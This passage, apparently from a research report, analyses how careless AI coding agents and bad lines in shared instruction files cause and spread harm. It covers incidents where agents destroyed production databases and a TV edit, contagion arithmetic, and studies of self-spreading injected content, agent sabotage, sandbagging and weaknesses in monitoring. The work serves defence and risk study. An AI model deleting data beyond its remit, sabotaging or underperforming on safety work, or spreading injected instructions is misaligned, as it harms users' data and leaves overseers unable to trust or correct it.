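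Other recoveries have been less complete. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July incident in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. In October, an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television competition weeks before its release. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to re-edit the season from the raw footage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that the broadcaster blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

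| Case | What was lost at first | What came back | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | database of executive contacts | the data | not reported |
| Course platform, February 2026 | 2.5 years of students' work, visible backups | all of it | about 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | production database and its backups | apparently all of it | 30 minutes after reaching Railway's chief executive |
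| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | production database | part of it | not reported |
| Swedish television, October 2026 | finished edit of a season | none of the edit | a complete re-edit |

In the PocketOS and course platform cases, the ordinary backups seemed to have been lost along with the data, and a copy that the customer couldn't see saved both businesses. An agent or support desk may also be wrong when it first says that data is gone.

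But these cases may make recovery look easier than it is. Crane's post about PocketOS had more than 6.8 million views, and most customers can't count on that kind of attention. On 13 April, less than two weeks before that post, another Railway customer asked for help with a deleted volume, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). It isn't clear whether an agent was responsible for that deletion.

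### Detecting, stopping and repairing

After a harmful action, full recovery requires someone to notice the problem, prevent further harm, and then repair the damage. How long each step takes depends a lot on the kind of harm.

When an agent deletes a production database, people usually notice quickly because something stops working, but by then the deletion is already complete. Grigorev found the course platform down soon after the command finished. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that in September, Claude Code allegedly wiped 48,000 of a developer's files in less than two minutes. Nearly all the recovery time goes into repair, and PocketOS spent much of that time finding somebody who could help.

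Repair can be slow even when an agent has destroyed only the environment a program runs in. According to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in December 2025, and a 13-hour outage followed. Amazon disputes this, describing a brief interruption to one service in one region and blaming access controls that a user had misconfigured. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that internal documents at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a later series of Amazon outages. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it.

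A bad practice in a repository tends to take much longer to notice than to delete. The refusal in Anthropic's shared notebook went unnoticed for three days, and the outdated instructions that Xu and Wu found at Supabase and OpenAI lasted 13 and 24 days. Deleting the line takes a minute but may not stop the behaviour. Similarly, OpenAI's agents built a new message board three days after the company took the first one offline. Repair then means going through perhaps 40 commits, and there are no good figures for how long that takes.

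The repair times in the table also come from customers who needed help one at a time. Suppose a bad instruction led agents to delete 1,000 databases at one hosting company on the same morning. If its staff restored them one after another at 30 minutes each, the last customer would wait 500 hours, or about three weeks. The company could probably write a program to restore them faster if its own backups were intact.

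### How much reversibility helps

Most harm to code is easy to undo if someone catches it soon, which is a good argument for tolerating some mistakes by agents. Anthropic relied partly on this argument in April. Its main monitoring system reviews what agents have already done, and the company argued that it would probably detect many of the actions that could lead to a catastrophe and could then reverse their consequences. For example, it thought it could reverse most of the harm from targeted sabotage of its safety research if it caught the sabotage reasonably quickly.

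The documented cases give this some support. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) collects 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Five included steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. So a company that investigates should usually be able to find out what happened. METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

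In the same document, however, Anthropic called after-the-fact monitoring "unsuitable" for actions that it can't recover from. For those, it has to rely on measures that block the action beforehand, such as security controls, and it found that their effectiveness varied by type of risk. It also thought it possible, though unlikely, that a model working around an obstacle could leave a permanent vulnerability. The ferry company should therefore worry more about what agents can do after reading a bad line than about which file the line is in.

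Companies can also make more actions reversible. After the PocketOS incident, Railway began delaying all deletions by 48 hours, including those that agents request directly, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. If these delays had been in place, PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion. But a delay helps only if somebody notices in time. A company would probably miss a 48-hour deadline if an agent deleted old tax records that nobody opens until the end of the year.

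A shared instruction could also weaken backups before anything goes wrong. Suppose the line in the ferry company's AGENTS.md had been "Backup step times out. Skip it." No test would fail, and nobody would have a reason to check the backups for weeks. Agents across the monorepo could leave dozens of databases without a recent backup, and a deletion that would normally lose a day's work could then lose months of records. Grigorev now has an automated system that builds a new database from each night's backup and checks that the database can be read. A test like that would probably reveal the skipped step by the next morning.

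## How fast spread must be to outrun correction

A company can find and remove copies of a bad line, but agents may be making more while it does. Whether the company keeps up depends on only a few quantities, and simple arithmetic shows which matter most.

### The catch rate that stops a chain

Suppose an agent follows the ferry company's note about the fingerprint check and writes it in *k* further places, and one later agent reads each of them. (A file that 30 agents read counts as 30 places.) Each reader adopts the note with probability *p*, and review stops a share *c* of the copies before anyone reads them. The reproduction number is then

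*R* = *kp*(1 − *c*).

The chain grows if *R* is above one. Setting *R* to one and solving for *c* gives the catch rate at which growth stops:

*c* = 1 − 1/(*kp*).

Nobody has measured *p* for a careless note. Papadopoulos and colleagues found rates of 17% for ordinary files and 55% for identity files in their chains. These rates can stand in for a low and a high value of *p*.

| Places each case writes to | Catch rate needed if 17% of readers adopt | Catch rate needed if 55% adopt |
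|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 82% |
| 100 | 94% | 98% |

Reviewers of public projects probably don't reach the figures in the middle row. In the pull requests that Yang and colleagues studied, reviewers raised a substantive point about the instruction file only about 28% of the time. Even if every such point had stopped a bad line, the number of cases would keep growing for a note that reached ten new readers per case, unless fewer than 14% of readers adopted it. Reducing *k* looks more promising, because with only two new readers per case, the number of cases barely grows even at the higher adoption rate.

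A company can also reduce *k* by cleaning up sooner. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives much the same formula, but calculates the number of contacts from how often an affected agent passes something on and how long it stays affected. If one agent a day reads a copy that lasts ten days, *k* is ten. Removing the copy after five days halves *R*, as would a review that stops half the copies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides spread into five factors: how often agents make contact, how long a carrier stays active, and the chances that the content arrives, works and persists. Because the factors multiply, halving any two cuts *R* to a quarter.

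### Just below one and just above it

If *R* is below one, a single first case leads on average to a total of

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*) cases.

With ten copies per case, an adoption rate of 17% and a review that stops half the copies, *R* is 0.85 and the expected total is about 6.7. The total climbs steeply as *R* approaches one. If a new model raised the adoption rate from 17% to just under 20%, *R* would reach 0.99 and the expected total would be 100. So if a company's review only just keeps *R* below one, a change that hardly anyone notices could make outbreaks much larger.

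A chain can also die out by chance when *R* is above one. Without review, *R* in this example is 1.7, and about a quarter of chains die out, usually within a few steps. Far more die out if the spread is uneven. If one case in ten causes 17 new ones and the rest cause none, *R* is still 1.7, but more than nine chains in ten die out. A company could see many harmless episodes and wrongly conclude that notes don't spread.

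The simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) come closest to measuring *R* for spread through files. In the larger ones, 30 AI assistants worked for different users and were connected only by the files those users exchanged. The researchers put content designed to spread into three of the files. Assistants infected early on infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, and *R* fell below one as uninfected assistants ran out. But 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions.

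In the study's main tests, assistants that read an infected file took up the content 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected, so limited exposure slowed the spread more than resistance did. This was a deliberate attack, and an outside service kept restoring its wording, so a careless note would probably spread much less.

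### One file that every agent reads

A line in a top-level instruction file doesn't need a chain. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day, all of them load the file, and 17% follow the line. (Here the 17% only has to cover following the line, since nobody needs to pass it on.) The number of affected sessions after *T* days is

1,000 × 0.17 × *T*.

At that rate, the line would affect about 14 sessions in two hours and 510 in three days, the time the refusal in Anthropic's notebook went unnoticed. A broadcast like this has no threshold below which it dies out. It continues at the same rate until someone removes the line, so halving the time to removal halves the number of affected sessions.

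A chain starts much more slowly. With *R* at 1.7 and a new round of copying each day, one case leads to about ten in total after three days. The chain doesn't overtake the broadcast until about day 13, when both have passed 2,000 cases. A chain with *R* at 0.85 never overtakes it, even if nobody finds any of the copies. The time to detection therefore matters most for a broadcast, while whether *R* is above one matters most for a chain.

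People may also notice a faster broadcast sooner. Suppose each affected session has a 1% chance of alerting someone. On average, a company gets its first alert after 100 affected sessions, however quickly they occur. That takes about 14 hours at a company running 1,000 sessions a day, and less than an hour and a half at one running 10,000. The larger company does worse after the alert. If removing the line takes another three hours, the smaller company has 21 more affected sessions and the larger one has about 210. At OpenAI, where staff saw the message board weeks before anyone shut it down, most of the delay came after the first alert.

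A broadcast can also start chains. If each of the 510 sessions starts a chain with *R* at 0.85, the expected total is 3,400 sessions, even if someone deletes the original line after three days.

### Which one a company is facing

| Where the bad line is | How it spreads | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level file of a monorepo | broadcast | hours until someone removes it |
| One folder of a monorepo | chain between folders | how many other files agents copy it into |
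| A popular package | broadcast, as projects install the release | hours until the registry withdraws it |
| One of many separate repositories | chain | how many repositories each agent can write to |

A monorepo can therefore have both problems. The booking agent's copy of the note reaches only agents working in the booking folder, so it is one step in a chain of copies until someone moves it to the top-level file.

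A single package can reach many projects, but at different times, because projects update on different schedules. If agents copy advice from the package, it can start a chain of copying within each company that uses it. A worm such as Shai-Hulud can also use each new infection to publish more infected packages.

Separate repositories give a company the best chance of keeping *R* below one. One maintenance agent that writes to all of them can undo this, because a problem can then reach every repository almost at once instead of passing from one to the next.

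### Whether the adoption rates are realistic

Rates for content bred to spread are probably higher than an ordinary note would reach. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for self-spreading posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After removing a large spam campaign from about 1.4 million posts, they found about 2,000 attempts, by roughly 400 authors, to make other agents pass something on. In the most prominent case, seven closely synchronised accounts wrote most of the posts. Some other agents followed the posts' instructions, but almost all of them stopped when the seven did. One partial exception lasted slightly longer, perhaps because people had taken an interest in it. Outside the laboratory, then, *R* was apparently well below one, and most of the apparent contagion was broadcasting.

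However, Moltbook may understate the risk in a repository, because agents are more suspicious of strangers' posts than of their own project's files. Wu and colleagues tested a setting with far more trust. They had a modified model with weakened safeguards begin each of 20 harmful tasks and stop just before the harmful step. They then gave this history to another model as its own earlier work and told it only to continue. Four models carried out the harmful step in 40% to 95% of the scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% when they had a normal task. The models were also more likely to carry out the harmful step after inheriting the unfinished work than when asked for it directly.

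This shows how differently an agent can behave when something harmful is already under way. But a half-finished action in an agent's own history influences it much more strongly than a line in a file does, and the experiment didn't test whether the second model would pass anything on. Wu and colleagues warn against estimating *R* from a one-step test like this one.

They also found that *k* may be larger than a company thinks. In one public coding agent's default setup, tasks that ran in separate containers still shared a network, and the researchers could pass a message from one container to another.

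### Copies that weaken, and copies that survive

The formula assumes that *R* is the same in every generation. If each round of copying made the note a fifth less contagious, a chain that started with an *R* of 1.7 would peak in the third generation and end after about 13 cases. But the ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied grew milder without becoming less contagious.

Selection can also help harmful instructions spread. In tests of four kinds of harmful or unwanted instruction, all four survived 20 hops. For two of them, most of the surviving copies were identical to the original. Some altered versions spread better than the originals, for instance after an agent softened an order or named a trusted source. In a codebase, a note that sounds more official might similarly outlast a clumsier one.

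Review could also select for harmful notes. Suppose half the notes use a wording that reviewers always catch, and half use one that they never catch. Agents mostly copy the wording they read, so every later copy of the second wording also gets through, and that chain has an *R* of 1.7. A company that measured only its average catch rate of 50% would estimate an *R* of 0.85 and think it was safe. This is more likely when reviewers share blind spots.

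Mixing models raises a similar problem. Suppose each case in either of two models causes 0.6 new cases among copies of the same model and 0.6 among copies of the other. Testing each model alone would give an *R* of 0.6, but in a company that uses both, *R* would be 1.2.

Defenders also adapt, and the formula is probably too pessimistic here because it ignores any search for other copies after the first catch. But a late response has to bring *R* well below one to prevent many further cases. If 100 cases are active when the company tightens its review, and *R* falls from 1.7 to 0.85, those cases lead to about 570 more before the chain ends. If *R* falls to 0.2, they lead to 25 more.

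### Networks with hubs

An average *R* can also mislead when a few places, called hubs, have far more connections than the rest. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) models computer viruses on networks like this. In the model, infected computers recover but can catch the virus again. The spreading rate is the rate at which an infection crosses one link, divided by the rate at which infected computers recover. An infection dies out on ordinary networks if its spreading rate is below some threshold, but this threshold disappears on very large networks with hubs, so even an infection with a low spreading rate can persist.

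Hubs matter so much because they are easy to infect and can infect many others. In a common approximation, the threshold is the average number of links per computer divided by the average of the square of that number. If 1,000 computers have five links each, the threshold is 5/25, or 0.20. If ten of them have 100 links instead, the average number of links rises only to about six, but the threshold falls to about 0.05.

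An infection can persist in a network without reaching much of it. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated that the infected share of the network they simulated is roughly 2*e*^(−1/(3*λ*)), where *λ* is the spreading rate. That is about 7% when *λ* is 0.1, but only 0.25% when it is 0.05. They thought this explained their records of 814 real viruses from 1996 to 2000. Most strains disappeared within two months, but the survivors typically lasted between six and 14 months at very low levels. Antivirus software could usually remove them within days or weeks of the first report, but people hadn't installed the fix. A bad line of code in a neglected repository could last in much the same way.

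Later work weakened the result. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* shows that the threshold disappears only if extremely well-connected hubs are common enough. The review *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* notes that real networks are finite and so have a threshold, even if it is low. Eguíluz and Klemm found in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* that tight local clusters, which the internet has, also protect against spread.

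The npm registry has hubs. A 2023 snapshot studied by He and colleagues contained about 1.57 million packages and 7.87 million direct dependencies, an average of five dependents per package, but a few packages reach a large share of the registry. However, a package passes its code only to the projects that depend on it. A package with 100,000 dependents and no dependencies of its own can't catch anything from them through ordinary updates, so it can infect many projects without being easy to infect itself. The theory applies much better when something carries the infection from dependents back to the packages they use, as Shai-Hulud did with stolen publishing credentials. The ferry company's maintenance agent is also a more dangerous hub because it can both catch an infection and spread it widely.

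### When AI systems build their successors

David Johnston of EleutherAI, an AI research group, applies similar reasoning to a slower process in a 2026 model. He divides the AI labour that builds future AI into cooperative and uncooperative parts. Uncooperative labour undermines oversight and tends to produce more uncooperative labour, and cooperative labour accidentally produces some as well. Developers fix only the misbehaviour they have observed, which Johnston estimates is about half of it today.

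With Johnston's central estimates, the uncooperative share rises from 5% and eventually settles at about 25%, well above the model's 10% threshold for high risk. Without copying, accidents alone would keep the share near 5%. Copying therefore causes most of the increase, much as it turns one case into several when *R* is just below one.

The model is perhaps most useful for comparing remedies. Roughly tripling the monitoring effort keeps the uncooperative share below 10%, and so does fixing known problems six times as fast. But no amount of faster fixing gets the share below about 8%, because developers can't fix problems they haven't noticed. For the same reason, faster fixing can't remove copies of a bad line that nobody has found.

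These percentages are not forecasts for codebases. The model follows generations of AI systems over months and years, whereas a bad instruction file can do its damage within hours. Johnston also has little evidence on how well uncooperative behaviour reproduces, and assumes it reproduces as well as cooperative behaviour. In the central run, all observed misbehaviour is assumed to be self-propagating, which Johnston says is not true today. If only a tenth of it were, the final uncooperative share would be about 1.5%.

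Johnston also found that the outlook gets worse if the rate of self-propagation varies over time. The same is true in the simpler formula, where a constant *R* of 0.85 gives an average of 6.7 cases per outbreak, but if half of outbreaks have an *R* of 0.75 and half 0.95, the average is 12. A company that adds agents in a hurry, or relaxes review before a deadline, could therefore lose more in those weeks than it gains from being careful in others.

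EleutherAI recommends measuring the reproduction number of misbehaviour for every known channel. A company could start in its own repository by putting a harmless but unusual naming rule in one instruction file and counting how many other files contain it a month later.

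## How large the harm could be

The harm from a bad line depends on what agents do because of it, however fast it spreads. No coding agent is known to have caused a catastrophe, meaning many deaths, or damage across many organisations that nobody can repair within months. But software has failed at thousands of organisations simultaneously, and those failures give some idea of what would cause a catastrophe.

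### Five failures for comparison

| Failure | Reach | Cost | Time to recover | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad, March 2016 | thousands of projects that used one npm package | a few hours of failed builds | about two hours | npm put the package back |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | hundreds of companies | about $10 billion | nearly two months at the shipping company Maersk | at Maersk, staff disconnected the whole network |
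| Log4Shell, December 2021 | virtually every organisation with a network | 33,000 hours of work at one US government department alone | weeks or months for many, perhaps a decade for the last systems | upgrades to each affected system |
| xz backdoor, March 2024 | two releases of a tool that most Linux systems use | mainly the work of removing it | a fix on the day of disclosure | an engineer who looked into a half-second delay |
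| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | about 8.5 million Windows machines | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies | ten days for about 99% of machines | CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes |

None of the five clearly qualifies. NotPetya comes closest, because it destroyed data at many companies, and a very large one needed almost two months to recover. Log4Shell and the CrowdStrike update reached far more organisations but did much less lasting damage.

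### An accident with no spread

The CrowdStrike outage is probably the best comparison for harm from careless agents, because nobody intended it. The failure was correlated, but it did not spread between machines. They all crashed because they had received the same file.

CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs deep inside Windows and regularly downloads files describing new signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one part of a version released in February 2024 expected 21 pieces of information, but another part supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for five months because the tests and the early update files accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the program never looked for it. On 19 July, a new file required the program to check that piece, and the program crashed Windows when it tried to read the missing data. CrowdStrike had run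 the file through an automatic checker, but the checker was also designed for 21 pieces. Several safeguards therefore missed the same error, as could copies of one model that review each other's code.

The file was available from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate of 8.5 million affected devices, which was less than 1% of Windows machines but enough to disrupt hospitals and airlines. On average, the file took down about 109,000 machines a minute. Withdrawing it protected machines that hadn't yet downloaded it, but many of the others were stuck restarting.

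CrowdStrike has since started releasing such files in stages. If it had sent this one to 1% of those machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A company could likewise give each new version of its top-level instruction file to 1% of its agents for a day before giving it to the rest. That would catch a line that breaks builds, but it would miss the ferry company's note about the fingerprint check, because that note doesn't break anything.

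The $5.4 billion estimate comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). Parametrix, which insures companies against outages, counted only direct losses at the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The outage affected 125 of them, including all six airlines, which lost about $143 million each. Parametrix expected insurance to cover at most 10% to 20% of the total.

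### When the spare copies fail too

The UK and US governments blamed the NotPetya attack on Russia, which denied it (Fortune, 2018). The attack began much like a bad package release. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) describes how the attackers hid the malware in updates to M.E.Doc, a tax program used by about 80% of Ukrainian businesses. The malware then spread by itself, using a stolen hacking tool and passwords it found in computers' memory.

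Maersk had installed M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa. Within minutes, NotPetya was crippling the company's offices and ports around the world, and staff needed about two hours to disconnect the global network. Seventeen of Maersk's 76 ports stopped operating.

Maersk found backups for most of its servers, but not for the roughly 150 domain controllers, which determine who can use which system. The company had set these up to restore one another, which would have worked even if a hundred had failed. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance of losing all 150 that day would be one in 10³⁰⁰. But NotPetya wiped every connected controller. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken the office offline, and employees carried its data to the UK by plane.

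According to CIO Dive, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, work that its chairman said would normally take at least six months.

An accident that reached as many machines as the CrowdStrike update and damaged them as badly as NotPetya could be much worse than either. Steinberg and colleagues cite the chairman's estimate that NotPetya cost Maersk $250 million to $300 million in total, or $5,100 to $6,100 for each machine it had to rebuild. If the CrowdStrike update had wiped 8.5 million machines at the same cost per machine, the total would have been about $43 billion to $52 billion.

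Labour might be a bigger problem than money. As many as 600 people worked on Maersk's recovery at once. At the same rate, restoring 8.5 million machines in ten days would take about 104,000 people. With a tenth as many people, it would take 100 days, and the event would arguably be a catastrophe. This is a rough calculation, and many companies would manage better than Maersk did. Parametrix found that businesses relying on physical computers took longer to recover from the CrowdStrike outage, so businesses using the cloud might recover sooner.

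Whether reckless agents could cause something like this depends on what they do and what they have access to.

### Many databases in one week

Suppose a popular package's installation guide advises deleting and recreating the database if a certain test fails. The advice is sensible for a test database. A new release then makes the test fail everywhere, and agents at 5,000 companies read the advice in the same week.

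For a company to lose its data permanently, its agent has to follow the advice, do so on the production database, and be able to delete the backups. To illustrate with invented figures, if each of these happens one time in ten, given the ones before, then out of 5,000 companies, 50 lose a database and five of those also lose the backups. But the backup losses may not be independent. If all 50 rent storage from a host that deletes backups along with the data, all 50 lose both. Maersk had a similar problem with its domain controllers.

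The chain would most likely stop at a backup that the agent can't reach. Such backups saved both PocketOS and the course platform after their ordinary backups disappeared. More careful models would help too. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, puts the model's rate of destructive actions at 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier. At the newer rate, 40 of the 5,000 agents would do something destructive, compared with 1,250 at the older one. The improvement might be smaller here, since an agent could take the package's guide as permission.

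Corrupting data slowly could be worse than deleting it, because wrong numbers can go unnoticed until they are in every backup. Suppose the ferry company's agents copy a faulty conversion that makes every recorded cargo weight, old and new, 10% too low, and the company keeps its nightly backups for 30 days. If nobody notices for a month, none of the backups will have the correct weights.

An error like this could also endanger lives, because staff might overload a ship. But the crew could still see how low the ship sits in the water, and many physical systems have a similar check that doesn't depend on the software. These checks also fail sometimes. In 2003, a bug in a monitoring program kept operators from noticing a local power failure, which grew into a blackout across much of the northeastern United States.

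Agents without any aims of their own could cause very high costs for a week, but probably few permanent losses unless many companies' backups share a weakness. A reckless agent deletes a backup only if it happens to be in the way, whereas one that aimed to destroy the data would look for every copy.

### One weakness in many programs

Agents could also do harm without intending to, by carelessly leaving the same security flaw in many important programs for an attacker to find later. Models tend to repeat their own flaws across unrelated programs, and agents copy flaws from nearby code. For a catastrophe, the flaw would also have to get past reviewers, and an attacker would have to find it before the programs' owners fixed it and use it to do lasting damage at many organisations.

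Log4Shell shows how widely a flaw in shared code can spread without any AI. The flaw was in Log4j, a free tool that records what a program is doing and that developers have built into thousands of other packages. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by a US government panel, traces the flaw to a feature that the project's team accepted in 2013 through its standard process. A security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it eight years later, and somebody else made it public before a fix was ready.

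Companies then had to find out where they were using Log4j, and nobody had a list. One US department spent 33,000 hours on this, roughly a year's work for 16 people. Yet by July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, and attackers had used it less than many experts predicted. The evidence is patchy, though, because reporting was largely voluntary and many organisations didn't record such attacks.

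The chain of events would therefore most likely stop after someone discovered the flaw but before anyone used it destructively. However, a flaw that agents had written into 10,000 separate programs would be harder to clear up than Log4Shell. The Log4j team could publish upgrades for everyone to install, but each of the 10,000 programs would need its own fix, and searching for a package name wouldn't find the affected programs. Attackers would have more work too, since an attack on one program might need changes before it worked on the next.

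AI may help both attackers and defenders search for a repeated flaw faster. Redwood Research observes that AIs are getting better at finding exploits, though its concern is that agents will use this skill to get around sandboxes and code review.

Defenders can't count on finding a flaw before attackers do. In February 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor into xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems use. It would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands remotely on affected machines. iTnews' *Curious engineer catches backdoor in Linux compression package* describes how Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it in March while investigating a delay of about 500 milliseconds. A careless flaw would be less well hidden than this backdoor, but it might not cause a delay that gives anyone a reason to look.

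Important systems also have protections that don't depend on flawless code. In its April analysis of deliberate backdoors in its own software, Anthropic counted limits and monitors on network traffic as a moderately effective extra protection. It also pointed out that software already contains vulnerabilities, so new ones matter only if they add a lot to the existing risk. If agents introduce flaws at about the rate people do, the main change may be that more programs share the same flaws.

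### Safety tests that go wrong together

A bad line of code at an AI company could have serious consequences even if it did little direct damage, because the company relies on its code to judge whether a model is safe. Anthropic considers pathways like this because they could make later harm more likely. It gives priority to those that might do so greatly, for example by raising the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more.

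Suppose the line in the company's monorepo is "Skip test cases that time out." A new model behaves dangerously in 50 of 1,000 test cases, and the dangerous cases tend to run longer. If 40 of them time out, along with 60 harmless ones, only ten of the remaining 900 cases are dangerous, and the measured rate is 1.1% instead of the true 5%. If every safety test uses the same code, comparing their results won't reveal the problem.

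This would end in catastrophe only if researchers believed the results, the company released or trusted a model it would otherwise have held back, and that model, or someone using it, then did great harm.

The chain is most likely to stop with researchers who don't take an agent's results at face value. In April, Anthropic said it didn't trust Claude's work without human checks in any critical part of its research. Its staff know the model's usual mistakes, which include overclaiming results and making simple errors that make a safety measure look less promising than it is. The company thought that even if the model deliberately underperformed on a high-priority project, this was unlikely to lead researchers to a fundamentally wrong conclusion or to make a given experiment take more than four times as long to implement correctly.

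But Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable and people check them less. It also expects monitoring to be less effective when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results than when it writes code. Accidental damage to Anthropic's safety systems could be subtle, as in the line about timeouts, although the company sees no reason to think it would be. Skipping slow cases is a common way to keep tests running, and a reviewer might well approve it.

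Mistakes in safety systems can go undetected for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that the company missed a gap in a classifier, an automatic filter, for eleven months. The gap led Anthropic to revise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. This case is not evidence of spread between agents.

Agents can spoil the tests without having aims of their own, but the final harm requires a person or an AI that has them. If the released model tries to seize power, the scenario involves more than recklessness. If a faulty test hides a weak safeguard and a person then uses the model to make a weapon, the intent comes from that person, and every AI involved could be merely careless. The agents could also spoil the tests on purpose. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case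 studies of frontier models sabotaging code while working as autonomous agents. An agent that does this is pursuing something other than its assigned task, so it isn't just reckless.

### Whether costly outages are the worst case

Anderson thinks AI companies underestimate correlated failures, and that these could become an existential risk if agents, or groups of them, keep showing very strong goal-driven behaviour in particular situations. Both of Anderson's examples, a takeover attempt and coordinated sabotage, go beyond recklessness.

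Redwood Research also expects the danger from spread to grow, partly because companies may let agents keep more memory and see more of what other agents are doing.

Anthropic was less worried in April, before Anderson wrote. It saw no reason to expect context-dependent misalignment to be strategic or covert, so it didn't expect a risk of significant harm at current capabilities. Its main concern was a situation that reliably triggers bad behaviour and also happens to offer a good opportunity to do damage, which it thought would be rare but possible.

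A trigger in a shared instruction file could make the combination more likely, because the agents that maintain safety tests and training systems would also load the file. The company would then depend mostly on monitoring, and a monitor that is a copy of the same model might go wrong too. Anderson recommends always using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from a different family.

Some evidence from the insurance industry suggests that outages would be costly but recoverable. Jonatan Hatzor, chief executive of Parametrix, said the CrowdStrike outage showed the "boundaries" of a systemic cyber loss as well as its possible extent. Three quarters of the Fortune 500 had no direct losses, and insurers can limit their exposure by covering a mix of industries and company sizes.

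Still, $5.4 billion is not an upper limit. The figure leaves out companies outside the Fortune 500, and Parametrix warned insurers not to rely on this one event when modelling future cloud failures. It also counts only financial losses, which are a poor guide to deaths. Healthcare companies lost the most of any sector, about $1.9 billion, even though most of the affected machines were working again within days. A hospital that had to wait 100 days for its systems, or that got them back with the wrong drug doses in the records, would be far worse off.
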